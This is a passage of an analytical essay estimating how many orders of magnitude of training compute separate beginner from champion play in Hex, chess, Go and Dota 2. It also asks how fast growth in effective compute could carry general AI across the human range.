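Berner and colleagues also found that, early in training, a batch eight times as large made learning about 2.5 times as fast. If steps took equally long at both batch sizes, training with the larger batch used 8/2.5, or 3.2, times as much data to reach the same skill.

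Applied to those numbers, the law gives a critical batch size of about 2.2 times the smaller batch. Even an unlimited batch would then have trained only about 3.2 times as fast as the smaller one, so the eightfold increase had already achieved most of the possible speedup. This is a rough estimate from a single comparison, and it applies only to early training. The same increase should help more later in training, when the noise scale is higher.

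### Language models

Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Developers usually train them on a huge collection of text just once, but as new text runs short, they have more reason to repeat it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that small batches gave better results when text was repeated. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with 64 passages per batch, while developers of comparable models have used 512 to 2,048. Min thinks this is probably because the noise in small batches makes it harder for the model to memorise the text. If so, the noise is useful, and using more chips to remove it can make the model worse.

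Training with small batches takes many steps. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Getting nearly all the possible benefit from the text would take about 214 passes through it and 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds a step, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large AI companies have many more chips than that. By Min's account, Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs for its Llama 4 models, so the time would be a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

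Dividing each step among more chips would help up to a point. In Min's simulation, eight times as many chips made the 70-billion-parameter run 3.75 times as fast, and adding more brought no further gain. That speedup would cut the 22.6 years to about six, on about 49,000 chips. Min calls the example illustrative because the experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and at most 3 billion tokens of text.

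The best use of chips also depended on the deadline. When the deadline allowed only 8,000 training steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the best result. When it allowed 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 GPUs did better than larger batches on more GPUs.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output, brings in another consideration. For a language model, each step involves writing answers to a set of problems, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters to make good answers more likely. Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, asked whether larger batches save time when the number of chips stays the same. Their rule is that

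training time = answers needed / answers processed per second

A larger batch therefore saves time only if it raises the processing rate by a bigger factor than it raises the number of answers needed. The rate can rise because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates, and one read can serve many answers at once. In one experiment, quadrupling the batch made answer generation 2.29 times as fast on the same machines.

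Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, the model learned about equally well from a given number of answers, provided that the researchers adjusted the step size. With the best of the larger batches, the model reached the target in 29% less time than with the reference batch of 128 problems, but with 2,048 problems it took longer than with 128. When the researchers doubled the reference batch without adjusting the step size, the model needed 67% more answers and training took longer.

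### What a buyer can change

Training hours depend partly on how many chips the developer buys, since the same run takes longer on fewer chips. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 4 hours using 5,000 chips to play the training games. With 500 chips, it would have needed the same number of games but taken about 40 hours.

Training time has a lower limit because some steps must happen in sequence. For a given method, the shortest possible time is the minimum number of steps multiplied by the time each one takes. Faster chips and quicker connections between them shorten the steps, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed, but adding more of the same chips eventually does neither. AlphaZero's limit is unknown because Silver and colleagues used the same batch size, 4,096 positions, for all three games, and estimating the minimum number of steps would require runs at several sizes.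 The 4 hours therefore reflect DeepMind's hardware and settings, and the shortest possible time may have been well below that.

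## Compute: how wide the human range is in orders of magnitude

Comparing systems by compute instead of training hours removes most of the effect of how many chips a laboratory owns. The width of the human range in compute is the number of orders of magnitude between the training compute that reaches beginner level and the training compute that reaches champion level:

width = log10(C_champion / C_beginner)

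If 10^15 FLOP produces a beginner and 10^18 FLOP a champion, the width is three orders of magnitude.

On a chart of skill against training compute, the width of the human range is the horizontal distance between the points where the curve reaches a beginner's rating and the champion's. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase covers the same distance. If the curve is a straight line, the width equals the rating gap divided by the slope.

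### The Hex study

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones wrote a compact version of AlphaZero and trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Each run used one consumer graphics card, and the runs took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

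Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at intervals during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. Jones used the results to give each copy an Elo rating. The best copies also played about evenly against MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Because Elo only measures differences, Jones fixed the scale by setting perfect play at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

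For each amount of compute, Jones then took the highest rating that any network had reached with it. These points form the compute frontier, which stays flat at the level of random play until there is enough compute to learn anything. It then climbs in a roughly straight line and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo for all seven board sizes. Each step up in board size takes about seven times as much compute to reach perfect play.

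On the 9×9 board, Jones's fitted curve rises 1,860 Elo from random to perfect play, at 510 Elo (before rounding) per tenfold increase in compute. That is a span of 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,400. Jones did not mark human levels on the chart, but the human range on this board must fit within that span, because beginners play better than random and perfect play is the upper limit.

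Jones also looked for sudden jumps in skill at particular amounts of compute, which might mean that the network had learned a key insight, but found none. Skill rose smoothly with compute, and curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones. Jones cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The measured slope implies slightly more, since doubling the compute adds 150 Elo and a 150-point lead wins 70% of games. The win rate would be exactly two-thirds in a much simpler contest, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that contest, a player with ten times as many draws wins at odds of 10 to 1, which is a lead of 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same 400 Elo per tenfold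 increase as a reference line for AI agents, because a system gains that much by making more independent attempts at a task. In Hex, extra training compute raised Elo somewhat faster than this.

### Other games have other slopes

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar study on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and each player ends their turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

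They describe the results in terms of playing strength, which is related to Elo by

Elo = 400 × log10(strength)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare strength to lottery tickets. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and a single draw decides the winner. If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength must grow as a power of compute:

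strength ∝ C^α, where α = (Elo per tenfold) / 400

Neumann and Gros found an α of 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, which means a gain of 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. They put α for Hex at about 1.3. A player with twice its opponent's compute should therefore score about 59 points from 100 games in either Connect Four or Pentago, and about 71 in Hex.

Neumann and Gros do not know why the slopes differ so much. The games could explain it, although Connect Four and Pentago have the same slope despite being quite different games, with at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. The difference could also come from the networks, since Jones made them both deeper and wider as compute grew, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. If so, the width of the human range depends on the training method as well as the game.

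Google DeepMind researchers have since extended this work to single-player games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two video games with automatically generated levels. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they gave every agent the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted lines also predicted results at up to 100 times the compute, which the average game score did not do reliably.

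Suppose the human range in some game is 1,800 Elo wide. At Hex's slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute, that range spans 1,800/500 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, so reaching champion level takes about 4,000 times as much compute as reaching beginner level. The other slopes give very different widths.

| Source of the slope | Elo per tenfold | Orders of magnitude for 1,800 Elo | Compute ratio |
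|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 3.6 | 4,000 |
| Independent attempts | 400 | 4.5 | 32,000 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 7.5 | 30 million |
| Craftax | 224 | 8.0 | 110 million |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 8.2 | 150 million |

The human range in chess is 2,082 Elo, which would be 4.2 orders of magnitude of compute at the slope measured in Hex. But that slope comes from small boards and may not hold in chess. A range in Elo is therefore of little use for estimating compute without a slope measured in the same game with the same method.

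### Why the curves are smooth, and when they are not

A theory first proposed for language models may explain why skill rises so regularly. It assumes that a task consists of many small pieces, some far more common than others, and that networks learn the common ones first. The frequencies are assumed to follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common piece appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. As compute grows, the network learns rarer pieces, and each adds a little less to its skill than the last.

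Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago closely follow Zipf's law. In Connect Four, their networks also judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the most common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. They then changed how randomly the programs chose their moves, which changed both the frequencies of positions and the slope of skill against network size. This supports a link between the two, although the relation was not the straight line the theory predicts.

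The same study found two exceptions to this pattern. In draughts and Oware, an African game played by moving seeds between pits, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then got worse. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached the limit of perfect play. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to how these games end. Many different sequences of moves lead to the same few final positions, so those positions come up unusually often in training. The larger networks became better at them and worse at the early positions, which matter more.

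Zheng and colleagues also found that in Craftax, the best network size fell as compute grew over part of the range. They conclude that predictable scaling laws need not exist for every task.

### Why a single run crosses the range so fast

On fixed hardware, compute grows in proportion to time. If a run reaches champion level at time t_champion, it passed beginner level at

t_beginner = t_champion / 10^width

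If the human range is one order of magnitude wide, the training run reaches beginner level after 10% of its time, and the remaining tenfold increase in compute takes the other 90%. If the range is two orders of magnitude wide, the run reaches beginner level after 1% of its time.

For AlphaZero, suppose that champion level came at 4 hours. (That was when it passed Stockfish, so it must have passed the best human earlier.)

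| Width in orders of magnitude | Beginner level | Time from beginner to champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 2 | 2.4 minutes | 3 hours 58 minutes |
| 3 | 14 seconds | Just under 4 hours |
| 3.6 | 3.6 seconds | Just under 4 hours |

The crossing takes about 4 hours whether champion level requires 100 times as much compute as beginner level or 4,000 times as much. Crossing times within a single run are therefore almost useless for measuring how wide the range is. They mostly measure how long the run took to reach champion level.

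Training time is also a misleading measure of progress within the run. If the human range is two orders of magnitude wide in compute and the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, AlphaZero would be halfway up the range after 24 minutes. The first half would take about 22 minutes and the second half 3 hours 36 minutes, although each requires the same tenfold increase in compute.

### One run and the best of many

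The last row of the table cannot be right for AlphaZero. Its self-play games lasted about 4 seconds each, so after 3.6 seconds it would have finished hardly any games, let alone learned from them.

The figure of 3.6 orders of magnitude is measured along a frontier, which takes the best network for each amount of compute. A small network uses little compute per move and reaches beginner level with little compute overall. A network large enough to become a champion uses more compute on every move, including the nearly random moves at the start of training. Suppose a small network reaches beginner level with 10^16 FLOP, while a large one needs 10^18 FLOP to reach it and 10^20 to become a champion. The frontier then spans four orders of magnitude between beginner and champion, but the large network's own training run spans only two.

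A single run can also exaggerate the width if another network would have reached champion level with less compute. Neumann and Gros found that their programs kept improving well after a larger network would have made better use of the compute. The trend in their two games may not carry over to chess, but if it does, AlphaZero's network was much too small for the compute DeepMind spent on it, and a larger one could have reached the same level with less.

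A frontier is a better guide to what a given budget can achieve than a single run's curve, which describes how one system developed. The two can differ by orders of magnitude, even for the same game and method.

### OpenAI Five, with human levels marked

Berner and colleagues plotted the skill of OpenAI's Dota 2 program against compute and marked where it began to beat a simple scripted program, amateurs, semi-professionals, a team of commentators and former professionals, and finally OG, the world champions. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

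The chart measures skill in TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Random play is at 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The scripted program, which beats beginners but not amateurs, is at about 105, and the version that beat OG is at 254. That gap is about as wide as a chain of 18 players above the scripted program, each beating the one below 80% of the time. In Elo it would be about 4,300 points, roughly twice the human range in chess, although the two systems do not convert exactly.

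OpenAI's announcements give the compute behind several versions and their results against people. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) described matches against teams from the 46th to the 99th percentile of players. After a public match in August, OpenAI (2018) published compute estimates for the June version and the one that played in August, and later revised those estimates. OpenAI (2019) stated that the version that beat OG had eight times as much training compute as the one that played at The International, the game's world championship, and the figure for the earlier version is calculated from that ratio.

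| Version | Petaflop/s-days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | 11 | Won two of its first three games against each of two teams, at the 93rd and 99th percentiles |
| 5 August 2018 | 35 | Won 2–1 against a team at the 99.95th percentile |
| The International, August 2018 | About 100 | Lost to professional teams |
| 13 April 2019 | 770 | Won 2–0 against the world champions |

In Dota 2, the version that could beat the world champions took 70 times as much compute (1.8 orders of magnitude) as the version that could compete with a 99th-percentile team. A large part of the human range in compute for this game therefore lies within the top 1% of players. The versions are not strictly comparable, because the rules became less restricted over the period and the June model came from an earlier run.

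Beginner level is harder to place because the curve climbs very steeply at the start, but Berner and colleagues' smaller experiments allow a rough estimate. These ran for about a week at an eighth of the scale of Rerun, a second full training run that began from scratch with the final version of the game and network. Based on Rerun's average rate of compute use, each experiment used about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. That was enough to reach 175 TrueSkill, far above the scripted program, so beginner level must have taken less.

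Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days and eventually won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. That is more than 60 times as much compute as the small experiments used, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The original run used 770 petaflop/s-days, more than 300 times as much as the small experiments, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. It needed more compute than Rerun partly because its network and the game kept changing, and the program had to adapt each time.

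OpenAI Five also provides a check on the derivation for a single run. It had trained for a month and a half by The International and for ten months when it beat OG, so the last eightfold increase in compute took 85% of the training time. At a constant rate of compute, it would have taken 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%.

The shape of the curve is less reliable. Berner and colleagues rated all the programs in the final version of the game, which put the older ones at a disadvantage because they had trained under different rules. The final program won 99.9% of its games against the one from The International, a lead of about 1,200 Elo for eight times the compute. That is 1,300 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, far steeper than in Hex, but part of the lead comes from the older program's disadvantage. Berner and colleagues also suspect that a game update and a new action they had given the program partly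 caused a sharp rise near 600 petaflop/s-days.

The compute figures for OpenAI Five include only the calculations that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of the run. The graphics chips that chose moves during self-play accounted for about another 30%. Neumann and Gros counted only self-play for their board games. Either choice gives a fair estimate of the range's width if the omitted part stays in proportion throughout training, because the width is a ratio of two totals from the same study and the omission cancels out. But the totals themselves are not comparable between studies.

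### What the rating scale does to the width

Frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, so AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 100 points in their 2017 match, even though it lost no games. In Silver and colleagues' shogi match, which had two draws in 100 games, it led Elmo by about 400 points despite losing eight games. Dividing a chess rating gap by a slope from a game without draws, such as Hex, could therefore underestimate the width of the human range in compute.

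Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. Jones worried that such cycles might have distorted the Hex ratings, so Jones re-rated every program from games against a single top program. The slope rose from 510 to 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. But on the 9×9 board the gap between random and perfect play also grew, from 1,860 to 2,150 Elo, so the width stayed at about 3.6 orders of magnitude.

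Reading both levels from the same chart is safer than combining an Elo gap with a slope from another source. Stretching or compressing the rating scale changes the heights on the chart but not the amount of compute at which the curve reaches each level.

Progress that looks smooth in Elo can look like a sudden jump on other measures of skill. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Elo has no fixed upper limit in many games, while a win rate cannot go above 100%. In the example of a 1,800-point range at 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a system's score against the champion stays below 10% for the first 2.8 of the 3.6 orders of magnitude, then climbs to 50% over the remaining 0.8.

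### Compute spent during play

The width of the human range in training compute also depends on how much compute the programs use when they play. Jones normally let each Hex program examine 64 positions before a move, then tested some with as few as one and as many as 512. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. Either increase adds 500 Elo, so ten times as much compute during play adds about 425. This holds only within limits, because the gains from a longer search eventually level off for any one network.

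Jones had expected to need much less compute in play than in training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the two traded off at a nearly even rate. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The rate compares multiples of compute, but the absolute amounts are very different. A Hex network that can reach perfect play on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so a 64-position search takes 32 million per move. Making the search 15 times as large adds about 450 million. Increasing a training run from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP adds 9 × 10^15, as much as the larger search adds over about 20 million moves.

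In chess, extra search can take a trained network across most of the human range. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* rates its network at 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Those ratings come from games against versions of Stockfish with limited search, so they may not match human ratings exactly. Taken at face value, they put the network well within the human range without search and far above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882 with search. AlphaGo Zero gained more from search in Go, going from 3,055 to 5,185 according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026).

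AlphaZero's training curve depends on search in the same way. The curve is based on games played at one second per move. If AlphaZero ran as fast in those games as it did in its matches, where it examined 80,000 positions a second, it was searching about 80,000 positions per move when it passed Stockfish. That is about 100 times the 800 simulations per move it used in self-play.

Search need not affect the width if every program on the chart gets the same amount. At the trade-off rate Jones found, giving them all 15 times as much search would cut the training compute needed for both beginner and champion level by a factor of ten. But if the stronger programs get more search, the chart understates the width. If the champion-level program searches 15 times as much as the beginner-level one, the range looks one order of magnitude narrower than it is.

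## From compute to years: the part played by better algorithms and bigger budgets

To turn the width of the human range into years, divide it by the rate at which training runs grow:

years to cross = width in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

The growth that counts is in effective compute, which allows for better algorithms as well as extra operations. If a new method needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a skill level that took an older method 10^19, each operation with the new method counts as ten with the old. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

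effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and budget, so its yearly growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of theirs. Suppose that in one year algorithms become twice as efficient (0.30 orders of magnitude), a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations (0.13) and budgets double (0.30). Effective compute then grows by 0.73 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5.4.

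On Jones's Hex curve, play improves from random to perfect over 3.6 orders of magnitude of compute. At a growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than tripling, covering that range would take 7.2 years. At one order of magnitude a year, it would take 3.6 years.

### Hours for the run, years for the field

On the same skill curve, AI can cross the human range in hours of training time but years of calendar time. Suppose a field's largest training run always lasts 24 hours, and this year's run has just enough compute to reach beginner level. If effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and the range from beginner to champion spans 3.6 orders of magnitude, the first run to reach champion level comes 7.2 years later. That run has about 4,000 times the effective compute of the first, but still lasts 24 hours because the laboratory has better algorithms and more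 and faster chips.

If that last run follows the same curve, it passes beginner level after about 22 seconds and takes the rest of the day to reach champion level. It therefore crosses the human range in a day, compared with seven years for the field. A network large enough to become a champion would pass beginner level somewhat later than 22 seconds, but it would still cross the range in at most a day.

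Chess history gives a rough check on the formula. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Their computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo. Deep Blue's engineers had used a similar figure of 200 points. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the 2,082 points from beginner to Magnus Carlsen's record correspond to 8.6 orders of magnitude of computing power. That would take 61 years at 0.14 a year, compared with 49 years by AI Impacts' dates.

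That is fairly close, but the check is partly circular, since the slope and the growth rate come from the same history. The slope also includes some gains that came from programmers' work rather than from computing power. Later programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, and a simple comparison of ratings with computing power can't separate the two effects.

### What better algorithms did for Go

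Go offers a cleaner measurement. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on about 27 graphics chips. This took 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo on the same model of chip. Wu, who developed KataGo, also compared how many positions the two programs' networks evaluated, adjusted for network size, and again found a factor of about 50. With equal search, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo.

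A factor of 50 is 1.7 orders of magnitude. If a field's effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from all causes, it takes more than three years to grow that much.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu trained KataGo again for about two days at a time, leaving out one change in each run. The last column shows how much longer KataGo would have taken to reach the same strength without each change.

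| Change | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | A quarter of moves get a full search and the rest a quick one, so the program finishes more games and has more results to learn from | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | The search has to try some unlikely moves, but training ignores the tries that came to nothing | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | The network combines information from the whole board when it evaluates one area | 1.60 times |
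| Predicting the opponent's reply | The network gets a second thing to learn from each position | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | Training can correct the network on the part of the board it misjudged, not just on who won | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific help | The network receives facts such as which stones the opponent can trap, and two small rules shorten the end of the game | 1.55 times |

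The product of these factors is 9.1. The first four, which could apply to other games, contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go contribute 2.6. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs stopped. KataGo also began with a small network that took less compute to run, and moved to one as large as ELF OpenGo's only after 7.5 days. Wu attributes some of the remaining difference to the software and hardware set-up.

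Global pooling, forced exploration and predicting the reply made little difference early in training and more later on. An improvement that helps mainly at high skill levels narrows the human range, so a field could cross it sooner than its yearly growth would suggest. An improvement that halves the compute needed for every skill level leaves the range as wide as before, measured as the ratio of compute between its top and bottom.

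### A chess run for $43.20

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Bertil Braun, September 2026) describes a 2.5-day run on an eight-chip machine, which cost $43.20 to rent. The program played 3.25 million games, using roughly 100 billion search simulations. AlphaZero played 44 million games. At 800 simulations a move and about 100 moves a game, that comes to about 3.5 trillion simulations, or 35 times as many.

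This would be a 35-fold improvement in algorithms only if the two programs were equally strong. Braun's top rating of 3,251 and AlphaZero's published ratings come from different opponents and conditions, so they don't show which program is stronger.

Braun based the 3,251 rating on 100 games against Stockfish 13, which could examine only 200,000 positions per move. The program won 25, drew 56 and lost 19, a score of 53%, which puts it 21 points above its opponent. Braun read the opponent's rating, 3,230, from someone else's published graph. The margin of error, 3,206 to 3,297, covers luck in the games but not errors in the graph. Those errors could be substantial, since two settings of Stockfish gave the program ratings 128 points apart when it ran only 100 searches per move. AlphaZero played a 2016 version of Stockfish with a limit on time instead of positions. A match between the two programs,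 or matches against the same opponents, would show how their strengths compare.

Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of full and quick searches, with a quarter of moves searched fully, but dropped it. The quick searches used 43% of the search effort, and the program did not use those moves as its main training examples for choosing a move. Finishing more games makes up for this loss in Go, where games are long, but Braun saw no sign that it did in chess, where games are shorter. An efficiency factor measured in one game may therefore be of little use for another.

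### Modern chess programs on old computers

For most of the history of computer chess, programs used nearly all their compute during games, so we can compare their algorithms by running a modern program at the speed of an old computer. Michael Hippke did this with Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang exists when computers are fast enough for a task but nobody has the algorithms to do it.

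Hippke made Stockfish play slower versions of itself and older programs, and estimated that Stockfish running on a 1994 home computer would match Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by two to three orders of magnitude.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used Stockfish's measured speed on old machines instead of general figures for processor speed, which moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so better algorithms would have brought this forward by about ten years. Stockfish's developers say the current version beats any human even on low-end hardware.

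Hippke's figures don't show that programmers in 1997 could have written Stockfish 8, because they leave out the compute used to develop it, including the large numbers of games its developers run to test changes. The omission is even larger for a program based on a neural network, because training the network takes far more compute than running it.

The 2021 experiment also shows how the value of compute changes with skill. Each row of the table represents a 16-fold cut in the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine.

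| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Between ratings of 1903 and 2802, well inside the human range, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 750 points, three times the 242 in the historical record. Part of the difference arises because games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating gaps, by a factor of about 1.7 in another comparison of Stockfish versions. Correcting for this still leaves about 450 points per tenfold increase. A modern program therefore seems to need a smaller proportional increase in playing compute to cross the human range than the succession of programs that actually crossed it did.

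At the top of the table, extra compute does very little. Stockfish gained about 150 points between versions 8 and 11. Doubling version 8's compute from 17.5 million positions would add 14 points at most, so it would need nearly 11 doublings, or more than 1,600 times the compute, to catch up. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, converts Stockfish's rating gains at a fixed rate of about 99 points per doubling:

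efficiency gain = exp(rating gain / 143)

Under that formula, the same 150 points correspond to a factor of only 2.9. Any figure for effective compute should therefore come with the skill level it applies to.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and proposed two tests. The first measures how little of the old hardware a new program needs to beat an old one. The second measures how much of the new hardware the old program needs to keep up with the new one. In his made-up example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to keep up.

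Hippke ran a version of the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, home processors priced under $1,000 became about eight times as fast. Algorithms therefore contributed 0.19 orders of magnitude a year and hardware 0.11, for a total of 0.30 with no increase in budget. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

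This result provides a check on the fixed conversion rate. Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 379 points on a rating list with many programs, and by 631 in Stockfish's own tests. The formula converts these leads into factors of 14 and 83, and the factor of 32 that Hippke measured lies between them.

Stockfish gained more from algorithms than from hardware, which is historically unusual. In 2013, Grace looked at six fields, including chess and Go, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

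### How fast effective compute grows in AI

Compute has grown much faster in AI than in chess, mainly because companies have bought so many more chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, projected that each year until the end of 2027 chips would become 1.35 times as efficient, manufacturers would make 1.65 times as many, and the leading company would increase its share of the world's AI compute by half. Together, these would multiply the company's compute by 3.4 a year, or 0.53 orders of magnitude, with only about a quarter of those orders of magnitude coming from better chips. This figure covers all the company's compute, so the compute used for its largest training run could grow faster or slower.

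According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude.

Neither figure includes better algorithms. Davidson estimated in 2023 that algorithms were doubling in efficiency about once a year, which adds 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), put total growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If Epoch AI's fivefold growth is the part due to hardware and budgets, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of three.

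The next table applies these rates to a range 3.6 orders of magnitude wide.

| Growth rate | Algorithms included? | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | No | 0.14 | 26 |
| Stockfish on home computers, 2013–2021 | Yes | 0.30 | 12 |
| Leading AI company's compute (Dean) | No | 0.53 | 6.8 |
| Largest AI training runs (Epoch AI) | No | 0.70 | 5.1 |
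| AI progress as a whole (Greenblatt) | Yes | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The human range is equally wide in every row, but crossing it takes 3 years at one rate and 26 at another. A slow crossing in an underfunded field is therefore weak evidence that the range is wide.

### How wide is the range for general AI?

Nobody has a chart like Jones's for general ability, so forecasters have had to guess the width from indirect evidence. Davidson's best guess is that the gap between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them as well as a human professional is 10,000-fold, or 4 orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible and describes the evidence, from machine learning and biology, as weak. A firmer constraint is that the gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training runs to AI that can do everything.

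Davidson first converted compute to years by hand. He estimated that effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Some of that growth would come from devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. That share can't keep rising for long, so growth would fall to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At an average of 0.5, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 8 years to cross, and the plausible range of 1 to 8 would take 2 to 16 years.

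Davidson's median estimate is nevertheless only 3 years. A fuller economic model, with more bottlenecks, lengthened the 8 years to 12. Letting AI do part of the research on algorithms and chips then shortened this to 5, because growth speeds up as the gap closes. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. This lowered the median to about 4 years, because the gap must be small if AI that can do everything turns out to be fairly easy to train. Including the chance that research on hardware and software is easier to automate than other work lowered it by another year. A tenth of the runs gave less than 0.8 years and another tenth gave more than 12.5.

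Most of the drop from 8 years to 3 comes from faster growth, and a little comes from a narrower range. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up AI research could accept Davidson's estimate of the range's width and still expect the crossing to take 8 to 12 years.

Greenblatt measured the range by how much people in the same profession differ. On this view, a tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI system by about 1.2 standard deviations, and also pays for three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. (In a normal distribution, one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of people.) Greenblatt calls the analysis speculative and says that the 1.2 has "huge error bars". It rests on several comparisons:

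- GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school test, and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.
- OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the last in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1.
- AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, though perhaps closer to 1 if the program plays without search.
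- The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6.

In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, the distance from median to best is 4.2 orders of magnitude, which AI would cover in 3.5 years at Greenblatt's growth rate. If each tenfold increase adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, as with AlphaGo Zero, the distance is 1.3 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, which would take one to two years.

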